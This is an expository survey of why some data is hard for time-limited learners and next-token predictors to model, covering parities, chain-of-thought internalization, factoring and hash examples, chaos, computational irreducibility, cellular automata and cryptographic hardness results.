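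a parity of all four. In general, the inverse of a sparse linear map is usually less sparse. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Transformers learned sparser maps of this kind more easily. They also trained networks on one such map and then changed a few of its entries. After 400 more training steps, the forward network had a slightly lower loss than the backward one.

They suggest that natural languages developed under similar pressure. People learn and teach a language in the forward direction, so changes that are simple in that direction are more likely to spread, and these changes are usually more complicated in reverse. But they didn't measure sparsity in any natural language. Linear maps are easy to invert by elimination, so this kind of gap would come from the difficulty of learning the inverse rather than computing it.

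Part of the backward model's extra loss may be a computational gap, and part may be loss that better training could remove. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, showed a weaker form of the same effect at larger sizes. Lack of capacity doesn't fully explain the gap either, since it grew with model size over the tested range. But nobody has shown that the best efficient predictor of text has a higher loss backwards. Papadopoulos and colleagues leave open whether backward models cannot represent the right predictions or merely fail to learn them. Longer training or settings tuned for backward text might narrow the gap, so constants fitted to loss curves could also depend on reading order.

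### Writing out the steps of a parity

Visible intermediate steps can make a much larger difference than reversing the text. Suppose a label is the parity of 8 hidden bits out of 30, and in one example those bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The running parities are

1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

Suppose the label is the parity of 8 unknown bits out of 30. It can be computed by XORing the relevant bits one at a time, which produces eight running parities, the last of which is the label. A learner that sees only the inputs and the label has to choose among 5,852,925 subsets. If the data also contain the running parities, the learner can work out each step separately, because the first running parity is a copy of an input bit and each later one is the parity of two earlier symbols. The last step has 666 possible pairs, drawn from the 30 inputs and 7 earlier running parities, and all eight steps together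 have fewer than 4,000 candidates.

This helps even statistical query learners, which need more computation as the number of candidates grows. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* reports a conjecture for fully connected networks that implies learning the 8-bit parity directly would take on the order of 30^7, or 22 billion, training steps, while learning a two-bit parity among 37 symbols would take on the order of 37. These figures ignore constant factors, but the exponent falls from 7 to 1.

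Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that recurrent networks can learn parities of large hidden subsets by gradient descent if the training data include intermediate results. The same holds for any function that an efficient program can compute, provided the data contain suitable steps. Eran Malach showed in 2023 that linear next-token predictors can also learn these functions from worked steps, so the steps can compensate for a very simple architecture.

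Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for Transformers in 2024. According to *Learning through Internalization* (2026), their network learns a hidden parity efficiently but must still write out the steps before it answers. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the input bits when the steps are visible, and a much weaker one when they aren't. A weak upper bound doesn't by itself show that learning is hard, but the statistical query results show that it is hard for learners that rely on averages.

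Keeping the steps in a consistent order also reduces the number of examples needed. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained Transformers on parities of up to 90 bits out of 100. When every example added the relevant bits in the same order, the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on how many bits were relevant. When the order varied between examples, the number grew almost in proportion to the number of relevant bits. Learning from steps in varying order is still far easier than learning from labels alone, since there are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 bits out of 100.

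### Removing the steps after training

A network that has learned from visible steps can sometimes learn to do without them. *Learning through Internalization* proves this for a simplified Transformer with one layer. Training starts with all the running parities and then removes them one by one from the left, until the network gives the answer immediately. Since the final network solves the task without visible steps, weights that do so must exist, and training only on inputs and labels fails because it can't find them.

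*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) arranges the computation as a tree. For the same eight bits, the parities of neighbouring pairs are 1, 0, 1, 0. Pairing these results gives parities of 1 and 1, and the parity of those two is 0, the label. With k relevant bits, the tree has log k levels, and a Transformer with log k layers can learn it in log k stages. If k is proportional to the input length n, each stage needs batches of slightly more than n² examples. Without the intermediate parities, the earlier limits on gradient training apply.

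Writing out steps also takes computation, because the network has to generate them. Finzi and colleagues trained Transformers to predict a row of cells 64 steps ahead under Rule 54, another cellular automaton. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out rows at regular intervals. Writing 2, 4 or 8 rows, including the final one, gave no advantage over direct prediction. Writing 16 rows, four steps apart, helped only above a certain amount of compute. At that threshold, the total description length and the epiplexity both fell abruptly, probably because the network had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly instead of relying on many approximate patterns.

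A program that computes a parity one bit at a time computes every running parity along the way, whether or not it prints them. The difficulty of learning the rule therefore depends on what the data leave out as well as on the process that generated them. The same is true of ciphers. AES repeatedly XORs its internal state with part of the expanded key, so anyone who saw the state before and after one such operation could recover that part of the key from a single example.

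## What perfect next-token prediction would require

A text often gives the result of some work without the steps that led to it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that this can make text harder to predict than to write. He claimed that the task GPT-4 and similar language models train on is "harder than being an actual human", because a person only has to produce their own words, while the model has to predict everyone's.

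His first example is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Such a list is easy to write but hard to predict from left to right. Another example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns any text into a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the text.

The post also gives examples that don't involve inverting a calculation. Predicting a news story would require foreseeing events that its author only had to report. Predicting a person's mistake requires modeling that person well enough to anticipate that particular mistake. And a writer can spend an hour on a verse that GPT-4 has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token.

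These examples don't all show a computational gap. Once the product is known, the primes have zero entropy, so any loss on them comes from a lack of computation or knowledge of arithmetic. But the text before a news report may not determine what happened, so part of the loss there may be Shannon entropy, which no amount of computation can remove.

### The factoring proof

Cao and Vempala give a short proof for the first example. Their texts have the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", where p₁ and p₂ are random primes of the same length, with the smaller first.

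A program can find the primes quickly by testing random 300-digit numbers, since about one in 690 is prime and fast primality tests exist.

For their result on prediction, Cao and Vempala assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can factor more than 1% of these products once the primes are long enough. They conclude that every efficient next-token model has a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the true distribution. Statistical distance, which is at most 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

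To see why, suppose an efficient model came closer than that. For more than 1% of products, it would have to give the correct factors a probability that isn't tiny. Anyone could then enter "The prime factors of m are", sample many completions, and check each one by multiplying. This would factor more than 1% of the products, which contradicts the assumption.

The same assumption also gives a lower bound on the log loss. Let φ(m) be the probability the model gives to the correct factors of m. A single sampled completion is correct with average probability E[φ(m)], which is at most 0.01. By the inequality used earlier for one-way permutations, the average loss on the factors is at least log 100, or about 6.6 bits. The true loss is probably much larger. A predictor that extracted no information from m would have a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the smaller of two 300-digit primes.

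### Valid samples and low loss

A program can generate perfect samples without being able to predict them. Suppose each line gives the 256-bit hash of a random passphrase, followed by the passphrase itself. If the passphrase has 100 bits of entropy, so does the whole line, but a feasible predictor would incur a loss of 256 bits on the hash and another 100 on the passphrase.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used this example to distinguish prediction from simulation. A simulator could produce valid lines by choosing a passphrase, computing its hash, and printing the hash followed by the passphrase. Training on log loss selects against this method, because a network that confidently predicted the hash of its own passphrase would almost always be wrong about the hash in the data and would incur a very high loss.

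The best feasible predictor instead gives every character of the hash equal probability and predicts the passphrase as if it had never seen the hash. Sampling from this predictor produces a random string followed by an unrelated passphrase. Anyone who can compute the hash function can quickly see that the two don't match.

Yudkowsky contrasts language models with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to distinguish them from real data. The first network could learn to write valid lines because it only has to produce convincing samples, not assign probabilities to lines written by others.

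The same commenter pointed out that the argument works only if the passphrases are hard to guess. If they all came from a list of 1,000 common passwords, a predictor could hash the whole list and find the right one after a few characters.

### How general the problem is

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) explains that standard next-token models can't represent a distribution whose next-symbol probabilities are infeasible to compute, because they do only a polynomial amount of computation for each symbol. More training data and more computation during training don't help. A model could represent such a distribution only if its number of parameters grew faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, as it would if the model stored a table of answers.

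Suppose a text contains a Boolean formula followed by an assignment of values that satisfies it. Checking the complete text is easy, but predicting the first value requires determining whether any satisfying assignment begins with a 1. Answering such questions for each value in turn would solve an NP-complete problem. If P differs from NP, a polynomial-time model must therefore fail on some formulas, though typical ones might still be easy.

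Lin and colleagues describe two kinds of model that avoid the limitation. An energy-based model scores a complete text without computing next-symbol probabilities, but sampling from it can be slow. A latent-variable model first chooses hidden values and then generates text that depends on them, as the writer of the list of primes does. Sampling from it is fast, but computing the probability of a given text may be infeasible because many hidden values could have produced it.

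Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, connect the problem to one-way functions in both directions. If one-way functions exist, every efficient next-bit predictor has a large excess loss on the earlier example of generator output followed by its seed. With an n-bit seed and 2n bits of output, the excess loss is at least (1 − ε)n bits, for any ε > 0 and long enough seeds.

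Conversely, suppose that no function is one-way, even if it only has to be hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths. Then every source of bits that an efficient program can sample has an efficient next-bit predictor. The statistical distance between the predictor's distribution and the source can be brought below any chosen inverse polynomial.

Mazor and colleagues also prove that an efficient next-token predictor is equivalent, to within 2 bits, to an efficient compressor that preserves alphabetical order, so that files earlier in the alphabet get earlier codes. With such a compressor, a binary search can find the range of codes for files with a given beginning, and the size of that range gives the probability of the beginning. For the list of hashes, an efficient compressor can store only each line's passphrase and recompute the hash. But sorting the lines by hash scrambles the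 passphrases, so this compressor doesn't preserve alphabetical order and can't be turned into a predictor.

If these assumptions hold and a fixed share of a body of text consists of such strings, no efficient predictor can reach the minimum loss on that text when the strings are long enough. The best efficient predictor would have a higher loss, which it could reach without factoring numbers or inverting hashes.

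### Inference that the generator never performs

When an inversion is feasible, a network may learn it even though the process that produced the data contains nothing similar. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with an example Ilya Sutskever gave in 2019. A model reads a murder mystery until just before the text names the murderer. To predict the name, it has to work out from the evidence who did it. The author may have chosen the murderer before writing the clues, without ever having to solve the case.

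Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version of this with Rule 30, the cellular automaton described earlier. They started from a random row of 32 cells and ran the rule for four steps. A language model then had to predict the final row from the starting row with its first h cells removed. Generating the data only requires running the rule and deleting some cells, but predicting the final row requires accounting for what the deleted cells might have been.

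A smaller example shows how this works. Take a ring of eight cells, hide the first two cells of 00111000, and run the rule for one step. The four possible starting rows lead to these results:

| Hidden cells | Row after one step |
|---|---|
| 00 | 01100100 |
| 01 | 11000100 |
| 10 | 10100101 |
| 11 | 10000101 |

Three of the four results begin with 1, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 3/4. If the first cell is 0, the loss is 2 bits and the rest of the row is certain. If it is 1, the loss is 0.42 bits and three candidates remain. The predictor then gives 1 a probability of 1/3 for the second cell, and continues in the same way along the row. In every case, the total loss is 2 bits, one for each hidden cell.

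In the experiment, the loss also fell to h bits, but the compute needed to get there grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues note that one would expect this growth if the network ran all 2^h candidates through the rule and eliminated those that disagreed with the cells it had seen. For small nonzero h, the epiplexity was also higher than with nothing hidden, because the model had to contain more than the rule.

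However, the task doesn't require exponential work when h is large. After four steps, each cell depends on only nine cells of the starting row. A program that reads from left to right can keep track of eight cells near its current position and four at the start of the row, which it needs again at the end because the row forms a ring. These twelve cells have at most 2^12 = 4,096 combinations of values, however many cells are hidden. The exponential growth in work reflects how these networks learned, and doesn't show that every efficient predictor would face it.

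In the second experiment, the inference was easier. The sequences came from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. For each text, Finzi and colleagues drew a random table of these probabilities for eight symbols and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The model was given the table with the rows for h symbols missing, and then had to predict the sequence.

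The model can look up the probabilities if the current symbol's row is present, but has to estimate them from the sequence so far if the row is missing. Suppose the row for A is missing, and A has so far been followed three times by B and once by C. If every possible row was equally likely at the start, the best estimate of B's probability is (3 + 1)/(4 + 8), or one third.

The networks first learned to look up the given rows. For the missing rows, they relied on how often each symbol occurred overall, and later learned to use the observed transitions. When only some rows were missing, the final loss matched the best possible, which requires both looking up the given rows and estimating the missing ones from the transitions. Epiplexity was also higher than when all the rows were present or all were missing. The generator always has the complete table and never estimates a row, so the networks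 must have learned to do so from being trained to predict.

This also holds for models that don't read from left to right. Finzi and colleagues point out that a variational autoencoder, which generates data from hidden variables, needs a second network during training to infer those variables from the data. Someone who only wants to produce samples can discard the second network after training.

They also conjecture that, for some data, the best time-limited model can be longer than the program that generated the data by more than any fixed amount, even if the model is allowed to run for longer than the program. With unlimited time, a function and its inverse differ in complexity by at most a constant, because a program can invert the function by trying every input. With limited time, the model may need a special method for each kind of inversion.

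### Kulveit's objections

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, criticised the comparison with humans in a comment under the post. He argued that brains also learn partly by predicting signals from the senses, and that predicting those signals perfectly would be just as hard. He gave the example of a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider. To make sense of what was on the screen, the friend needed a model of vast numbers of particle collisions and of the detectors that recorded them.

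So the difficulty of the ideal task doesn't distinguish language models from people. Kulveit suggests comparing tasks at a stated level of performance, but then neither is clearly better. People can't predict internet text as well as GPT-4, and GPT-4 couldn't predict sensory signals well enough to function as a person.

Kulveit also argued that we can infer little about what a trained system will do from the minimum of its loss. We can infer almost nothing about people's abilities from the fact that they try to predict lottery numbers, and offering someone a million dollars to prove that P differs from NP in five minutes doesn't make them cleverer. A system with limited resources has to use them where they reduce the error most, so it would use hardly any on a list of random numbers.

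Yudkowsky also claims that it would be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking as humans do. But going through the reasoning that led to someone's systematic mistakes may be the way to predict them with the least computation. Kulveit thinks limits on computation could push a model towards human ways of thinking or away from them, depending on its architecture.

Yudkowsky replied that his post was meant to refute a narrower claim. Some people had argued that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it, because it would have no use for further abilities. He agreed that predicting text perfectly is no harder in principle than perfectly solving the tasks humans evolved to solve, and said he had never claimed otherwise. Kulveit accepted that there is no ceiling at human level but still thought the post's argument for this was faulty.

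The factoring example refutes the ceiling as a claim about the minimum loss, but it is much weaker evidence about training. If no feasible network can predict the factors better than it would by ignoring the product, then no change to the weights will lower the loss on the factors below that level. Training can push a model beyond the abilities of the people who wrote its data only if predicting the data requires inferences that those people didn't make but that a network can learn. The Markov chains are a small example of such data.

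### Rare examples and measured performance

Cryptographic examples would also contribute very little to the total loss. Suppose a training set of 10 trillion tokens has an average loss of 4 bits per token and contains a million lines like the hashes and passphrases above. Perfect prediction would reduce the loss by 256 bits per line, or 256 million bits in total, which is less than a thousandth of a percent of the 40 trillion bits for the whole set.

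Some inferences that matter to a reader have little effect on average loss. If a murder mystery has eight equally likely suspects, knowing the culprit saves 3 bits when the text first names them. At 4 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens has a total loss of 400,000 bits. A model that failed to identify the culprit could therefore have almost the same average loss as one that succeeded, although later mentions of the crime might add a little to the difference.

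Measurements support Yudkowsky's narrower claim better than the cryptographic examples do. Cao and Vempala cite *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, a 2022 comparison by Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger, Lawrence Chan and Euan McLean. The models of 2022 wrote worse than many of the people whose text they predicted, so a model can be better than people at predicting text without being better at writing it.

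The comparison doesn't show what people could achieve with practice or a narrower task. Kulveit notes that GPT-4 models the writing of all humanity, a task that doesn't suit a single human mind. He compares GPT-4 to a shop's recommendation system, which serves a hundred million customers better than any person could, though a person who studied one customer closely would probably serve that customer better. He suspects that humanity as a whole would predict text better than GPT-4 if each person studied one other person's writing.

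## Chaos and computational irreducibility in natural data

The weather and turbulent streams are hard to predict, even though nobody hid a seed in them. A predictor may fail because it doesn't know the present state precisely enough, or because it knows the state but lacks the time to compute what follows. More computation helps only in the second case.

### Unrecorded digits

The logistic map takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. It is a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences between starting points grow until they dominate the outcome.

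The growth is easy to follow if we write x as sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1. By the double-angle formula,

4 sin²(πθ) × (1 − sin²(πθ)) = sin²(2πθ),

so each step doubles θ, and only the part after the point matters. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so 0.10110... becomes 0.0110... and then 0.110.... Someone who knows 20 binary digits of θ can therefore forecast x for about 20 steps. After that, x depends on digits that nobody recorded. If the starting point was random, those digits are coin flips, and even a predictor with unlimited time can't guess them. Each step reveals one new bit, which belongs to the Shannon entropy of the data. Measuring θ a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps.

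After n steps, x is sin²(2^n πθ). Anyone with enough digits of θ can compute this directly, without working through the earlier steps, so computation isn't the obstacle here.

A predictor that can no longer track the digits can still learn how often x falls in each region. If θ is uniformly random, x is below 0.1 about 20% of the time, above 0.9 about 20% of the time, and between 0.45 and 0.55 only about 6% of the time. These frequencies form the map's invariant distribution, which stays the same from one step to the next.

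Finzi and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape. They trained a language model to predict the state, to 10 bits of precision, at a time by which small errors in the starting state would have grown by a factor of e^30, about 10 trillion. The trained model's loss was almost the same as that of a model that never received the starting state. But its samples came close to the invariant distribution, which is hard to work out from the equations without long simulations.

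This loss is statistical if the simulation used digits of the starting state that the model didn't receive. If the simulation started from exactly the rounded state the model received, the equations determined the answer, and the model lacked only the computation to find it.

### Wolfram's thesis

In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many simple processes have no shortcut for predicting their outcome. Even a predictor that knew the rule and the starting state would have to run a million steps to find the state after a million steps. Wolfram called this computational irreducibility.

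Some processes that look disordered have shortcuts. Under Rule 90, another cellular automaton, each cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours. When the rule is applied twice, the middle terms cancel, and each cell becomes the XOR of the cells two places away on either side. After 1,024 steps, each cell is the XOR of the starting values 1,024 places away on either side, so a predictor can compute the whole row in a single pass.

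Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, treat Wolfram's thesis as a conjecture and show that computational irreducibility is difficult to define. Requiring every method to pass through exactly the same states as the process would fail, because a program could compute slightly altered states and correct only the last one, which would avoid the true states without saving any work. Their definition instead requires any method that computes state n to produce, for every earlier step, an approximation that a program can convert to the true state in roughly 1/n of the total time. They prove that if a process meets this definition, no method is faster than simulation.

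It is hard to prove that a particular process is computationally irreducible. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) lists Rule 110 among the automata that still lack a rigorous proof. By contrast, *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) claims that any process able to run every computer program must be irreducible, and Rule 110 can run any program encoded in its starting row.

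The two claims rely on different definitions. The argument from universality is a proof by contradiction. If some predictor could always tell, in far fewer than n steps, whether a program will print 0 or 1 by step n, one could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and prints the opposite of the prediction. This program would finish before step n, so the prediction would be wrong. Therefore no shortcut works for every program. Zwirn and Delahaye use a related theorem to show that no one can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² n.

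But this rules out only shortcuts that work for every starting state. A row of zeros stays zero forever under Rule 110, and most other starting rows could have shortcuts too. Wolfram's question also applies to a process run from one fixed start, a case that standard complexity classes don't cover, as *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out.

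### Slow processes and pseudorandom ones

An irreducible process doesn't have to look random. Suppose such a process produces a bit at each step, and we print every bit twice. Computing the output takes as long as before, but a predictor that just copies the previous bit gets every second bit right.

A pseudorandom generator can let anyone with its key compute any output directly, without computing the earlier ones. The JAX generator does this by encrypting a counter, so its billionth output takes about as much work as its first. To someone without the key, the output looks like coin flips.

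The time limits on the predictor also differ. A good generator's output is unpredictable even to predictors that run for far longer than the generator, because they don't have the seed. But any predictor with at least as much time as an irreducible process takes can simulate it, so the process is unpredictable only to predictors with less time.

### Breaking Rule 30

Wolfram proposed Rule 30 as a random number generator in 1985. The secret key is the starting values of a ring of cells (he suggested 127), and the output is the sequence of values that one chosen cell takes over time. According to Wolfram Science, Richard and Carl Feynman were among those who tried to break the generator and failed.

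Meier and Staffelbach (1991) found an attack on the Rule 30 generator, described in *Analysis of Pseudo Random Sequences Generated by Cellular Automata*. When the successive rows of the ring are written under one another, the output forms a column. Because the left neighbour enters Rule 30 through an XOR, any two adjacent columns determine the column to their left. An attacker who also knew the column to the right of the output could therefore work leftwards around the ring and recover the key.

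To find that column, the attacker guesses the starting cells to the right of the output cell and runs the rule forward, with the known output as the left-hand boundary. Most guesses are wrong, but many of them still produce the correct column.

For example, suppose the key is 01011 and the first cell produces the output 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The column to its right begins 1, 1, 1, 0. Every guess with a 1 in the second cell gives this column, regardless of the other three cells, because 1 OR anything is 1. The attacker's first guess therefore succeeds half the time. In longer rings, the OR similarly blocks the influence of distant cells, and a change in one cell spreads left by only about one cell every four steps. For columns of 17 values, Meier and Staffelbach found an average of about 42 possible columns, out of 131,072 sequences of that length.

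With 200 cells, their attack took about 23,000 tries on average for the easier half of the keys, while searching all the keys would take around 2^199. They estimated that a secure version would need about 1,000 cells.

The attack recovers a hidden starting row but doesn't make Rule 30 any faster to run forward, so Rule 30 could be irreducible and still make a weak cipher at the size Wolfram proposed. The attack also doesn't settle whether very long rings are pseudorandom, or whether skipping some of the column's values would make the output safer. *How local rules generate emergent structure in cellular automata* (2026) notes that basic structural properties of the rule remain open problems.

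### Predictable behaviour at a larger scale

Someone who wants to predict a process may not need every detail. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's pressure and temperature follow simple laws.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for similar laws in all 256 elementary automata, the family of one-row automata that includes Rule 30. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single symbol, discarding the other details. This works if the symbols of a block and its two neighbours always determine that block's symbol N steps later, because the symbols then follow a rule of their own.

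Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Suppose we divide its cells into blocks of three and write 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block. Under Rule 146, a run of three or more 1s can arise only from a run that was two cells longer one step earlier. A block therefore consists of 1s only if it and both its neighbours did three steps earlier. So every three steps of Rule 146 update the block symbols by one step of Rule 128, in which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. Large runs of 1s shrink by two cells per step, however disordered the rest of the pattern is.

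Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a description for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30, and didn't know whether a search with larger blocks would succeed.

Some of the descriptions contain very little information. In Rule 110, the pattern 01010 can occur only in the starting row. A description that writes 1 for blocks with that pattern and 0 for all others therefore contains only 0s after the first step. This prediction about an automaton that Israeli and Goldenfeld consider irreducible is correct but not useful. Their result shows that an irreducible process can have predictable features, but an observer may not care about those features.

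### Networks trained on different rules

Finzi and colleagues measured how much structure networks could learn from three elementary cellular automaton rules. Transformers with up to nine layers received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row determines the later row, so the Shannon entropy of the later row given the starting row is zero for all three rules.

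Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the flips cancel, and the row has moved 48 places to the right. The networks quickly learned this, and epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under Rule 30, the loss didn't improve, so the time-bounded entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was close to zero. Under Rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the epiplexity was high.

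A short program solves the Rule 30 task with 3,072 cell updates, so the flat curve doesn't mean that the task is hard in the cryptographic sense. Networks learned to run Rule 30 forward in the earlier experiment with eight steps, but 48 steps were apparently too many for these networks to carry out or to learn from the final row alone.

Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that travel across the row and collide. A predictor without the time to simulate every step can learn how gliders move and what happens when they meet. For example, Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, has a glider that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid, a predictor can work out where the glider will be after 400 steps by shifting it 100 cells diagonally, without simulating any of them. But the predictor has to store a separate description of each kind of pattern and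 collision, so its total description can become much longer than the rule itself.

Finzi and colleagues use this to define emergence. In their definition, two observers with different time limits need about equally long models to predict a single step. To predict many steps, the observer with less time needs a longer model, and the difference in length grows without limit as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

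Finzi and colleagues' evidence that such a trade-off occurs in practice is the earlier experiment on Rule 54, in which writing out intermediate rows helped only above a certain amount of compute. Below that threshold, epiplexity rose with compute for the networks that predicted the final row directly, as one would expect if they were learning more patterns and collisions. Finzi and colleagues infer this strategy, and the switch to direct simulation, from the description lengths. They think natural data will rarely show a sudden drop in epiplexity like the one at the threshold, because simulating the underlying process usually takes far too much compute. They expect more compute to keep revealing more structure.

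### Complexity and transfer

Training on automata can also help with unrelated tasks. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models, each on a different elementary rule. They then froze the internal layers and trained only new input and output layers on visual puzzles and chess moves. Models trained on chaotic or complex rules generally did better than those trained on uniform or periodic ones. The complex rules, which include Rules 54 and 110, gave the best results in chess.

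Some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, gave poor results on the harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rules may be too random to predict. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes the parity of three cells, and Rule 105 gives the opposite value, so one step is easy to predict. The other training task was to predict five steps ahead, when each cell depends on the parity of nine cells in a row of 100. Both rules have shortcuts like Rule 90's, but gradient training is slow to find parities of that size, which may explain the poor results for these two rules.

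Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained language models on automata before training them on text. Each automaton had a 12 × 12 grid of cells with ten possible values, and its rule was a small random neural network. The rule changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to infer it from the preceding rows. For a model with 3 billion parameters, training on automata first reduced the later perplexity on web text by about 6%. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so the gain is about 0.09 bits per token. In another comparison, first training on 164 million automaton tokens helped more than first training on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

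Simpler automata worked best for models later trained on code, and more complex ones for mathematics and web text. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers. The models therefore probably carried over a general ability to find and use patterns in the context, since no individual rule was useful for predicting text.

A network can also miss a rule that is easy to find. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) gave networks eight frames of an unfamiliar automaton on an 8 × 8 grid and had them predict the next eight. Each rule is a table with 18 entries, one for each combination of a cell's value and its number of live neighbours. The eight frames contain 448 examples of cell updates, and Guo and Liu kept only test sequences in which these examples included every entry needed for the prediction.

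A standard convolutional network predicted 96.3% of cells correctly but got all 512 cells right in only 18.9% of sequences. After Guo and Liu changed the network to process adjacent frames together, which links each situation to its outcome, it got every cell right in 99.7% of sequences. The standard network's errors were a failure of learning, because a short, fast solution existed and training found it after a small change in architecture.

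### The digits of pi

A short program computes all the digits of pi without a seed or an unrecorded starting state. Their Shannon entropy is therefore zero, and the definition of a pseudorandom generator doesn't apply because there is no random seed to average over. But someone who has to guess a digit at an enormous position, without time to compute it, can do little better than give each value a probability of 10%, which gives a log loss of 3.32 bits per digit.

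Skipping steps does not always make a computation fast. A formula that Simon Plouffe found in 1995 gives any chosen digit of pi in base 16 without computing the earlier ones. But the work still grows slightly faster than the position of the digit, so very distant digits still take a long time to compute.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues analysed how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. They treat each probability as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner announces new prices every day, and polynomial-time programs trade at those prices. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

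Suppose the statement on day n is "the digit of pi at position 2^(2^n) is a 7". The sequence of statements is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if a tenth of them are true on every infinite selection of days that an efficient method can make, even one that uses the reasoner's own prices. If the price were 15 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell a contract on each of those days that pays $1 if the statement is true. It would collect at least 15 cents per contract and pay out an average of 10. By waiting for earlier contracts to settle before selling more, it could limit its risk while its profits grew without limit. A logical inductor's prices never allow this. The same argument with buying rules out prices that stay too low, so the price must converge to 10 cents.

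The theorem assumes that the digits are pseudorandom in this sense, but nobody has even proved that each digit of pi appears a tenth of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for a logical inductor, but it is far too slow to use. The theorem also gives no practical bound on how long convergence takes.

The reasoner can have the program for pi from the start and still assign 10% probability to each possible value of a distant digit. These probabilities move close to 0 or 1 only once it has had time to compute that digit.

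## Whether hardness results apply to natural data

The rules in hardness theorems are usually constructed to be hard to predict, as decryption functions and hidden parities are, while English and the weather were not designed that way. The implications of these theorems for natural data depend partly on whether the theorems concern rare cases or typical ones.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. It is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of the inputs from a given distribution. A problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on average if the hard inputs are rare enough.

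PAC learning is a worst-case standard, since a class counts as hard if every efficient learner fails on some rule with some input distribution. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao (2008), in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, point out that different learners may fail on different rules, so there may be no single rule and distribution on which they all fail. The hard data might also come from a distribution that no efficient process can sample from.

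Other theorems concern a rule chosen at random. If the rule is a pseudorandom function, every efficient learner fails for almost all keys, even on uniformly random inputs. The strongest theorems concern a single source whose outputs are nearly all hard to predict, such as a generator that uses fresh seeds. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) proves a version for infinite sequences. If one-way functions exist, an efficient program can sample sequences that almost always have short, fast descriptions but that efficient betting strategies can't exploit to the same degree. Conversely, if such a source exists, so does a slightly weaker kind of one-way function.

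Some theorems stated for the worst case also imply average-case hardness. Karchmer shows that the method Kearns and Valiant used to derive hardness of learning from encryption also yields an efficiently samplable distribution over rules on which every efficient learner fails.

Oliveira and Santhanam proved that a standard class of circuits is either learnable in subexponential time or contains pseudorandom functions. Their proof also shows that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. If every learner fails on some function in the class, a min-max argument gives one distribution over functions on which all the learners fail. But the distribution can differ for each input length, and there may be no efficient way to find it.

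For these classes, there is also little middle ground between easy and hard. A learner can always look up nearly all 2^n values of a function with n input bits. Oliveira and Santhanam proved that a learner only moderately faster than this can be converted into an accurate learner that runs in subexponential time, even if the original learner's predictions are barely better than guessing.

### When every source is predictable

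Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, showed that an efficient predictor can extrapolate every efficiently samplable source if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Extrapolating a source means accurately estimating the probabilities of what comes next for almost every beginning the source produces.

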